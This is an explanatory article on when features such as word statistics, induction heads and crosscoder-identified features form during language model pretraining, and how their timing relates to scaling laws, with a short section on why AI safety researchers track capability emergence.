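# When important features emerge in neural network training, and what this explains about scaling laws

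## Background: training runs, features and scaling laws

A neural network begins training as a large set of random numbers. By the end, it represents properties of its input, such as the language of a text or the topic of a sentence. Researchers call these internal representations features. Features appear at different points in training, and a growing body of research examines when they appear and why they appear in that order. Scaling laws, which come from a separate line of work, are formulas fitted to many training runs that describe how a network's error falls as its size, data and computing power grow. The question connecting the two subjects is whether the order in which a network learns things produces the regular curve that these formulas describe.

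### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. It takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model's loss on the last word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Its exponential, the perplexity, expresses the model's uncertainty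 as a number of equally likely tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that gave each one equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

Gradient descent brings that number down in small steps. In each step the computer runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss. It then works backwards through the formula to find a slope for every weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. Each weight moves a little against its slope:

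new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

A weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. Practical methods refine this rule, and developers usually raise the learning rate over the first few thousand steps, then lower it gradually until the end of training. The procedure contains no instructions about grammar or facts. A network acquires a feature because a series of small weight changes, each of which reduced the loss on some batch, happened to produce it.

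A typical run in the study by Kaplan and colleagues lasted 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is about half a million tokens per step and 131 billion in total, or between five and six passes through a training set of some 23 billion tokens. A copy of the weights saved during a run is called a checkpoint. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) describes the Pythia suite, a family of 16 open models with 154 published checkpoints each. Researchers find out when a feature appeared by looking for it in successive checkpoints, so the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely they can date it.

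After pretraining, the stage described so far, developers train the model further, mainly by reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Raschka says that, roughly, pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets it access that knowledge.

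### Features, circuits and superposition

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers called activations. A feature is often a direction in the space of these numbers rather than a single number. Similarly, a screen stores each colour as amounts of red, green and blue. It stores no number for yellow, but adding red and green and subtracting twice the blue gives a measure of yellowness. Pure yellow scores high, white and grey score zero, and blue scores below zero. In a language model, a similar weighted sum over thousands of activations might be high when the text is in French and low otherwise.

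Weights connect the features of one layer to those of the next. A circuit is a group of features and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. For example, a language model could have a circuit that raises the probability of a closing quotation mark when the features "a quotation is open" and "the sentence has ended" are both active. The best-known circuits in language models contain an induction head. This is an attention mechanism, a part that moves information between positions in the text, and it continues a sequence by copying what followed the current token when it appeared earlier.

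A layer with *m* activations can fit only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than the layer has dimensions by letting them overlap, which researchers call superposition. Imagine a hotel bell-board with five lamps for ten rooms, where each room lights its own pair of lamps. The porter can identify a room that rings alone, but if two rooms ring together and light four lamps, he can't tell which two they were. Superposition works in a network because most features are absent from most pieces of text, so they rarely interfere with one another, though the interference still adds some error. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of a language model's loss to this interference and finds that this part is proportional to 1/*m*. Superposition is thus one reason why a wider network should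 predict better, separate from any effect of when it learns its features.

### The scaling formulas

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed simple power laws. For models of different sizes, each trained nearly as far as it would go on ample data,

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

and for large models with limited data, stopped before they began to memorise it,

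L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

Here L is the loss on text kept out of training, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), and D is the number of training tokens. The constants N_c, about 8.8 × 10^13, and D_c, about 5.4 × 10^13, only set the scale. They are the values of N and D at which the formulas would give a loss of exactly 1. The first formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a billion parameters and 1.99 for ten billion.

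The same study fitted the course of a single run, by adding to the size term a second term for the number of steps S:

L(N, S) = (N_c / N)^0.076 + (S_c / S)^0.76

With S_c at about 2,100, the second term is 1 after 2,100 steps, 0.3 after 10,000 and 0.03 after 250,000 (counting steps as if the batches were very large). Most of the reduction in loss from longer training therefore comes early. But the formula fits only after an initial period, so it does not cover the first steps, when the loss drops fastest.

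Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data into one formula with a floor under it:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is not fully predictable. A / N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B / D^b is the penalty for a finite number of updates on a finite sample. Any loss splits into three such parts by definition, but the power-law form of the second and third is an assumption. The researchers took that form from theory for simpler cases, then fitted it to more than 400 models and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

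The exponent in a scaling law determines how much more of a resource a given improvement requires. Suppose the reducible loss, the part above the floor, falls as 1 / X^0.08, where X is some resource. To halve it, X^0.08 must double, so X must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.08) = 2^12.5, or about 5,800. Increasing X tenfold removes only 17% of the reducible loss. With an exponent of 0.34, halving the reducible loss requires just under eight times as much of the resource.

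The 2020 formulas have no floor, so their exponents describe the whole loss, while the 2022 exponents describe only the part above 1.69. The larger 2022 exponents therefore don't show that the later models improved much faster. With unlimited data, increasing the model size from 100 million to a billion parameters in the 2022 formula lowers the size penalty from 0.77 to 0.35 and the total loss from 2.46 to 2.04. That is a 17% drop in total loss, the same as an exponent of 0.08 would give without a floor. To compare a measured exponent with a theory, one has to know whether it describes the whole loss or only the part above a floor.

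The 2022 study is better known for its practical advice. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. For ten times the budget, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion. They tested this at the AI company DeepMind by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher, on more than four times the text and for about the same computation. Putting both models into the fitted formula gives:

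| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total loss, with E = 1.69 | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size hurt its performance slightly, but its additional training data helped more. It correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

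The two studies disagreed partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues used checkpoints. They gave every run the same learning rate schedule, so the learning rate was still high in the middle of a run. The loss at that point was worse than it would have been in a run designed to stop there, which made short training look less effective than it is. Treating a run's checkpoints as finished models causes the same problem in other studies.

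Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, the ratio only minimises training loss for a given training budget. Many developers train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimate that the leading models exceed the ratio by a factor of up to 100.

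### What a scaling law holds fixed

A scaling law describes what happens when one training recipe is scaled up. The recipe includes the architecture, the mixture of training text, the way text is split into tokens, and the training method. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, but the data matter much more. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained models on text from progressively simpler language generators and saw the exponents shift steadily. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two statistics of the training text.

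Real recipes change every year. In small-scale experiments with open recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han found that improvements in data over that period were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in computation, and improvements in models to a 3.7-fold increase. They measured this with test questions because models trained on different data are hard to compare fairly by their loss on any one text. A new recipe can shift the curve, and it can also change the exponent if its benefit grows with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses such improvements, which do little or nothing in small runs and more and more in larger ones.

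In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the models had not trained on. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

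That graph plots models by date, each with its own size, data and training method. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training computation. Even then, they would not form a scaling law unless the recipe had stayed the same. Under a fixed law, a resource that grows tenfold every year gives shrinking gains. For example, with an exponent of 0.08, a reducible loss of 0.50 falls by 0.084 in the first year and by 0.070 in the second. So a speed-up means that resources grew faster than before, the recipe improved, or the measurement is off, none of which requires a scaling law to have broken. A commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*) suspects that both the recipe and resources contributed, with two years of accumulated research going into one model around March 2026 and larger runs following it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity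 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility of a measurement problem, since OpenAI changed its tokenizer along the way and the sample of held-out text was small, though its author doubts that this explains the shape.

### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

Pachocki's post also matches abilities to points on the curve, and 杨 (2026) lists them with their values in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason effectively in written steps. Major abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and models began to solve long-open mathematical problems near 0.76. Between GPT-4 and those solutions, perplexity fell only from 2.5 equally likely tokens to 2.1. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities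 would come at which loss. The labels are retrospective, and later training also differed between these models, so the list cannot show that any ability arrived at a sharp threshold.

Comparisons across many tests show the same mismatch. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, observe that the average loss can follow a smooth power law while performance on single tasks improves steadily, levels off or even gets worse with scale. Some abilities seem to be absent over a long stretch of training or a large increase in model size, and then appear within a short one. A smooth average is compatible with this if a network learns many separate things, each fairly abruptly and at a different time. It is equally compatible with abilities that build up gradually before a test can detect them. The loss curve alone is not enough to distinguish these two cases, which differ in when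 a network learns what matters.

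## What counts as an important feature, and what counts as early

Whether a network learns important features early or late depends on how one measures importance and training time. The same observations can support opposite answers under different measures.

### Measures of importance

A feature can vary with a property of the input and influence later computation, as the definition in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) requires, and still hardly matter. There are at least five ways to rank features by importance:

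- Reduction of average loss: how much higher the loss over all text would be without the feature.
- Use frequency: the share of the training data on which the feature helps prediction.
- Causal effect on a chosen task: how much performance on that task changes when researchers remove or alter the feature.
- Number of dependents: how many later features the network would learn more slowly, or not at all, without this one.
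- Consequence for people: how much good or harm the feature makes possible for those who use the model, or for those whom its users could hurt.

A feature lowers average loss by roughly the fraction of tokens where it helps multiplied by its average gain on those tokens. Suppose a feature for closing quotation marks helps on one token in 100 and lowers the loss there by 0.3, which takes 0.003 off the average. Suppose also that knowing two common medicines are dangerous together helps on one token in a million and lowers the loss there by 3, which takes off 0.000003. The quotation feature is then a thousand times as important by average loss, but the medicine feature would matter more to a patient who asks the model about those two medicines.

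Experiments with filtered training data show a similar disagreement in real models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They kept the total number of training tokens the same. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no apparent overall loss on tests of common sense and of knowledge outside biology. The deliberately broad filter also removed much harmless text, so the dangerous knowledge itself probably contributed very little to general performance.

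Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data token by token. Their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable drop in biology, other sciences or the humanities. Its loss on medical text matched that of an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation.

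A feature's causal effect on a task can change during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints of the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that finds one shared set of features across several checkpoints, and ranks the features by their effect on a language task. Low-level features, such as detectors for particular tokens, weakened, while detectors for general grammatical categories grew stronger. Ranking features only at the end of training would therefore miss some that were very important early on.

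A feature's dependents, meaning the other features that rely on it, are the hardest to count. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier framework in which skill B depends on skill A if training on A reduces the data needed to learn B. Their own study used composite tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases the composite task appeared no earlier than its components, but in the other 22 it appeared before at least one of them. The researchers built the dependencies into the tests, and the model may solve a composite task without using the component skills. Order of appearance alone cannot establish that one feature depends on another.

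### Linear, logarithmic and scale clocks

The simplest measure of how early a feature appears is the share of training steps completed. By this measure, a feature that appears at step 10,000 of a million-step run appears 1% of the way through. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase in the step number covers the same distance, so the stretch from step 1 to step 10 is as long as the stretch from 100,000 to a million. The run spans six tenfold increases, and step 10,000 comes after four of them, so on this scale the same feature appears two-thirds of the way through.

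Measuring how far through training a feature appears involves an arbitrary choice on both a linear and a logarithmic scale. The linear measure depends on when the developers stop training. If a feature appears at step 10,000 of a million-step run, it appears 1% of the way through, but continuing to two million steps changes that to 0.5% without changing how the network learned it. The logarithmic measure depends on the starting step, which can't be zero because zero has no logarithm. In the million-step run, step 10,000 is two-thirds of the way through if the scale starts at step 1, but one-third if it starts at step 1,000. Steps also differ in size between runs. Kaplan and colleagues used about half a million tokens per step, and many later developers use several million, so tokens are a safer unit for comparing runs.

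The choice between a linear and a logarithmic time scale makes a large difference in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), which studies small models learning tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication. Across all models and tasks, the models acquired the tasks between step 100 and step 56,000. They typically learned the easy ones within 2,500 steps, which is the first 4% of that range on a linear scale but the first half on a logarithmic one.

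Any date also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has learned something. *The Geometric Anatomy* requires an accuracy of at least 50% at three consecutive checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tried two rules, a fixed accuracy and a fixed fraction of each model's best score. Under the fixed-accuracy rule, different models learned the tasks in much the same order (the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means identical orders). The agreement was much weaker under the relative rule. A poor model can reach most of its best score early without being able to do the task.

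The third way to measure how early a feature appears is by scale, meaning the size of the smallest model in a family that has it. *Position* (2025) treats training time, data and parameters as separate resources, and a shortage of any one can prevent a skill from appearing. In the simplified model it discusses, a network with room for N skills can learn only the N most frequent ones. Under that model's assumptions, more frequent skills also appear sooner in training, so skills appear in the same order during a training run as they do across networks of increasing size.

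In real networks, the order in which features appear during training can differ from the order in which they appear as models get larger. A large model might learn a skill in its first thousand steps that a small model is too small to learn at all, which makes the skill early in training but late in scale. Another skill might fit into a very small model but take a hundred thousand steps to learn at every size. Some features are also common but hard to learn, so frequency alone does not determine either order. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, the "nano" model never reached 50% accuracy on the hardest multiplication task, which several larger models learned between steps 43,000 and 56,000. Larger models also generally learned the hard tasks in fewer steps, so size affects when a model learns something as well as whether it can.

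### A worked example: OLMo-7B

OLMo-7B is an open language model with seven billion parameters, which Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, released with its data and checkpoints. Its vocabulary has 50,280 tokens, so a uniform guess has a loss of ln(50,280), or about 10.83 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). According to Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, who fitted its loss curve, the loss was about 2.64 at step 4,600 and 2.03 at the end. The share of the fall that had happened by step 4,600 is

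(10.83 − 2.64) / (10.83 − 2.03) = 8.19 / 8.80 = 93%

The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for OLMo 7B* lists a checkpoint near the end of the training run, at step 556,000, after 2.46 trillion tokens. Step 4,600 is 0.8% of the way to that checkpoint.

| | Loss | Equally likely tokens | Linear clock | Logarithmic clock (from step 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 10.83 | 50,280 | 0% | – |
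| Step 4,600 | 2.64 | 14 | 0.8% | 64% |
| Step 556,000 | 2.03 | 7.6 | 100% | 100% |

The 93% is slightly too high. The figure of 2.64 is where two straight lines, fitted to the early and late parts of the curve on logarithmic axes, cross. The actual curve bends gradually and passes above that point, at about 2.9 to 3.0, which lowers the share to around 90%. Either way, if importance means reduction of average loss and time is measured on a linear scale, most of what mattered in this run came extremely early, before the learning rate had finished its initial 5,000-step rise.

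The calculation does not show that the model had 90% of its eventual capabilities by then. It measures progress from a uniform guess, which is such a low starting point that late improvements look small by comparison. After step 4,600 the model still nearly halved its uncertainty, from the equivalent of 14 equally likely tokens to 7.6. This improvement of 0.61 nats is also about four times the difference in loss that OpenAI's figures show between GPT-4 and the models that began to solve open mathematical problems, though the comparison is rough because those losses were measured on different text.

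Groeneveld and colleagues tracked accuracy on eight tests, mostly of common sense and elementary science. Accuracy trended upwards on seven of them during training, and on many it rose sharply in the last 1,000 steps, when the learning rate fell to zero. Other capabilities had barely appeared by the end. The finished model scored 28.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and Ai2 reports that it scored 8.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

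Low scores like these don't prove the relevant features were missing. After further training on instructions and example answers, the same model scored 47.3% on MMLU. Some of the knowledge may have been there already in a form the test could not detect, though the extra training could also have taught the model something new. A test score shows when a capability became measurable, but the features behind it may have formed earlier.

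### Why AI safety researchers ask

Knowing when important features form helps researchers decide which checkpoints to inspect. Thorough testing takes substantial resources, and evenly spaced checkpoints are a poor record of early training. OLMo-7B has more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, but only four of them (steps 1,000 to 4,000) fall between the start of training and step 4,600, so Mircea and colleagues had to leave the model out of part of their analysis. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* describes how Ai2 repeated the beginning of a later model's run and published a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. These checkpoints help if the important features form early, but if dangerous abilities depend on rare text or long training, it makes more sense to test later checkpoints.

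Timing also affects what developers can do about a problem. Rathi and Radford stress that removing a capability from a pretrained model is extremely hard, which is a reason to catch it while it forms. Liu and colleagues suggest that if models learn in a stable order, simple tests could show whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule.

The other reason is that a dangerous ability could arrive without visibly changing the loss. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, describes the loss as an average over many thousands of subtasks, so a new circuit that serves one of them may barely change it. Suppose a skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a million. Learning it lowers the average loss by only 0.000002. If the losses on single tokens varied independently with a standard deviation of 2, the average over a batch of four million tokens would fluctuate by about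 0.001, which is 500 times as much. Testing every checkpoint on the same text avoids this noise, but the change in loss still combines the effect of the new skill with that of everything else the model learned between checkpoints.

Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, bases its work on Murfet's research programme. Its launch post, *Announcing Timaeus*, proposes that sudden transitions organise learning, and that finding and understanding them could lead to tests that prevent dangerous capabilities from developing. In the discussion of the post, Murfet expects transitions to vary in size, and researchers to find the large ones first because these change how the whole network computes. His main example is the formation of induction heads together with in-context learning, the ability to make use of earlier parts of a text. One reader took this to mean that large transitions plausibly correspond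 to major gains in capability. This would help safety work, since the most consequential changes would also be the easiest to detect, but a single well-studied example is weak evidence for it.

Murfet also describes how the approach could fail. There might be a few large transitions and then a gap, with all the transitions relevant to safety so small that finding them would take a great deal of computation or much better methods. According to the launch post, nobody yet knew how common transitions were or whether they made a good target. The reader who linked large transitions to gains in capability had at first doubted that detection alone would be much use, because detectors might go off all the time and only understanding what each transition changed would help.

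Measuring the loss on narrower text partly solves this problem. The effect of Rathi and Radford's filter was obvious on medical text but barely detectable on general tests. However, this works only for subjects that someone has thought to check. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025) instead search for groups of examples on which the loss changes at the same time, so they don't need a list of dangerous skills in advance.

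## The order in which language models learn

The best evidence on the order of learning comes from the Pythia suite of open models. The suite includes weights saved at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000. Each step covers about two million tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about two billion tokens, or 0.7% of the run. Few other models have checkpoints from before that point.

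### Single tokens and word pairs

An untrained language model gives every token about the same probability. Its easiest improvement is to learn how common each token is. A model that has learned only this gives "the" the same high probability everywhere, even after "San", where it hardly ever occurs. Learning which words follow which corrects that mistake and raises the probability of "Francisco" and "Diego" after "San". An n-gram model predicts from counts of n-word sequences, which are single words when n = 1 and pairs when n = 2.

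*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints with those of n-gram models, for n from 1 to 5, on words from sentences outside the training data. The checkpoints' predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, and so on up to five-word sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse, most of all in larger models. The same order appeared in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on two training datasets, and in Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the standard transformer architecture.

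Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities these models gave to words. A model that has learned grammar will also give common phrases high probability, so its predictions will correlate with n-gram probabilities whatever it computes internally. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the networks store tables of counts.

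Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, examined the beginning of this process in Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They measured how far the models' predictions were from the true frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

where P(x) is the share of probability that the model gives to token x, and Q(x) is that token's actual share of the text. If one token makes up 90% of a text and another 10%, a model that splits its probability evenly has a divergence of 0.51. A model that has learned the frequencies has a divergence of zero.

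The divergences for single tokens and for pairs both fell to low values early in training. Over the same period, the loss approached the entropy of these distributions, the lowest loss a predictor could reach from such statistics alone. Much of the steep early fall in loss therefore comes from simple word statistics, and this fall dominates any ranking of features by average loss.

### Copying from earlier in the text

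Induction heads can predict a rare name from its earlier use in the same text, which word-pair statistics can't do. Suppose a text begins "Ms Okonkwo locked the office. Later, Ms", and treat each word as one token. "Okonkwo" almost never follows "Ms" in the training data, but it is the obvious continuation here because it followed "Ms" earlier in the text.

An attention head computes, at each position in the text, a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector at the current position matches a "key" vector at each of the others. Copying a name takes two heads in different layers:

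1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. It adds that token's identity to the current position's activations. The activations at "Okonkwo" now include the information that the preceding token was "Ms".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "Ms" produces a query that matches positions whose preceding token was "Ms". The best match is "Okonkwo", so the head gives that position most of its weight and raises the probability of "Okonkwo" as the next token.

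The induction head relies on information that the previous-token head has already moved, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. This dependence also suggests that models learn the previous-token head first, since an induction head has nothing to match without it.

To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by an exact copy of it. No word statistics help with random tokens, so only copying works. The prefix-matching score of a head is its average attention weight, over the second copy, from each token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. For a sequence of length n,

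score = (1/n) Σ α(i, i − n + 1), summed over i from n + 1 to 2n

where α(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j. With n = 50, position 60 repeats position 10, so the score counts the weight that position 60 gives to position 11.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic used this score in a 2022 study that made induction heads the standard example of a sudden transition. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) reports that Olsson's team found the heads in models of every size with at least two layers. The heads form abruptly and very early, after 1 to 3 billion tokens, once the model has learned word pairs. Some also copy more abstract patterns, such as a colour followed by an object. Olsson's team argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a claim that others have since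 tested by blocking or forcing the heads during training. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed one important form of in-context learning, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, to a different set of heads.

Aoyama and colleagues then asked what determines the date. They trained small models with various batch sizes (B, the number of sequences per step) and context sizes (C, the number of tokens per sequence), and fitted this formula for the step at which the prefix-matching score begins to rise:

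step = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. The formula's predictions, converted to tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed token counts. Pythia used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, so the formula predicts about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, which is less than 0.3% of the way through the run.

Induction heads also form only if copying predicts the training text well enough. In artificial text where repeating an earlier continuation was correct only one time in ten, they never formed, however often there was a chance to copy.

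Even for such a sharp event, the measured date depends slightly on the test used. In one of the runs, the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences rose a little later than the attention score. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so it does not change when the correct token moves from last place to second.

### Following features with a crosscoder

Attention scores work for a mechanism that researchers already know about. To follow thousands of unknown features at once, Ge and colleagues adapted the crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rebuilds each set of activations from a few of them. If researchers train a separate one for every checkpoint, they then have to work out which entry in one dictionary corresponds to which entry in another. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for all the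 checkpoints together:

1. The researchers run the same text through every checkpoint. For each token x, they record the activations a_t(x) in one layer at each checkpoint t.
2. An encoder combines the activations from all the checkpoints into a single list of feature strengths, f(x) = σ( Σ E_t a_t(x) + b ). The sum runs over checkpoints, and the function σ sets weak values to zero.
3. For each checkpoint, a separate decoder rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list, â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t.
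4. Training adjusts the encoders E_t, the decoders D_t and the constants b and c_t to make the reconstructions accurate while using few features. The penalty on a feature grows with its strength f_i(x) multiplied by the length of its decoder vector at each checkpoint.

The length of a feature's decoder vector, called the decoder norm, indicates at which checkpoints the feature exists. A feature has the same strength f_i(x) at every checkpoint, so any difference in its contribution must come from the decoder. Suppose a feature for French text has a strength of 2 on some token, in a layer with only two activations, and its decoder vectors are (0, 0) at step 0, (0.3, 0.4) at step 1,000 and (0.6, 0.8) at the end. The norms are then 0, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each vector by the strength gives the feature's contributions, which are (0, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6). At a checkpoint where the model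 has no such feature, a long decoder vector would make the reconstruction worse and increase the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero.

Doubling all of a feature's strengths and halving all its decoder vectors would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The rise and fall of one feature's norm is still meaningful, but the raw norms of different features can't be meaningfully compared, so Ge and colleagues divide each feature's norms by their maximum.

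They also checked the decoder norm against a simpler method. For each feature in a small crosscoder, they trained a linear classifier at each checkpoint to detect from the activations whether the feature was active. The classifier's error had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norm, so features with a higher norm at a checkpoint tended to be easier to detect there. But the labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the test can't show that the model uses these features.

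Many crosscoders penalise features in proportion to their strength. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that this can make a feature shared by two models look specific to one of them. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong features, which should reduce the problem.

### Most features begin near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues applied crosscoders to the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000, and dictionaries of up to 98,304 features for the small model and 32,768 for the large one. Some features, mainly detectors for single tokens, existed before training. These weakened sharply around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded.

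Most of the remaining features began to form around step 1,000, after the model had largely fitted the single-token and word-pair statistics. Some formed abruptly and others slowly, and they reached full strength at many different times. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, and the direction changed more slowly from then on.

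Ge and colleagues propose that training has a statistical phase, in which the model fits coarse frequencies, followed by a phase in which it builds distinct features in superposition. To test this they estimated how much of the layer's space each feature has to itself:

share of feature i = |D_i|² / Σ (u_i · D_j)²

Here D_i is the feature's decoder vector, u_i is that vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features j. A feature at right angles to all the others has a share of 1, and two features with identical vectors each have a share of one half. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in Pythia-160M. This fits the idea that the features of the random network are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

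The near absence of new features before step 1,000 may be partly due to the method. A sparse dictionary is good at finding properties that are absent from most text. Word frequencies matter for every token, so the model could represent them in a dense form that a sparse dictionary doesn't describe well. Both models also trained on the same schedule with the same number of tokens per step, so their agreement doesn't show that the turning point would come at step 1,000 with different training settings.

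The order after step 1,000 is clearer. Using simple rules, Ge and colleagues picked out three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B:

| Type of feature | Number found | When they mostly form | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: responds to what the preceding token was | 230 | Steps 1,000 to 5,000 | 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Induction: responds when a pair of tokens is about to repeat | 827 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 | 7% to 70% |
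| Context-sensitive: active throughout a particular kind of text | 822 | Steps 10,000 to 100,000 | 7% to 70% |

Previous-token features come first, as the two-step copying mechanism suggests. Induction features are dated much later than step 390, around when induction heads should begin to form, partly because the two measurements track different things. The formula for induction heads estimates when the best head starts to attend to the right place. The crosscoder tracks hundreds of narrower features in the middle layer, such as one for variable names already used in a piece of code. A model could copy crudely early on and spend much of the rest of training learning to recognise particular kinds of repetition.

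To test whether complicated features generally come later, Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features. It rated each feature based on the ten passages that activated it most, on a scale from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time at which the features reached full strength, so they accounted for only about 10% of the variation in timing. The true relationship could be stronger, because noise in the ratings would weaken the correlation. The correlation could also be partly an artefact, if the example passages for late-peaking features merely look more varied to a language model.

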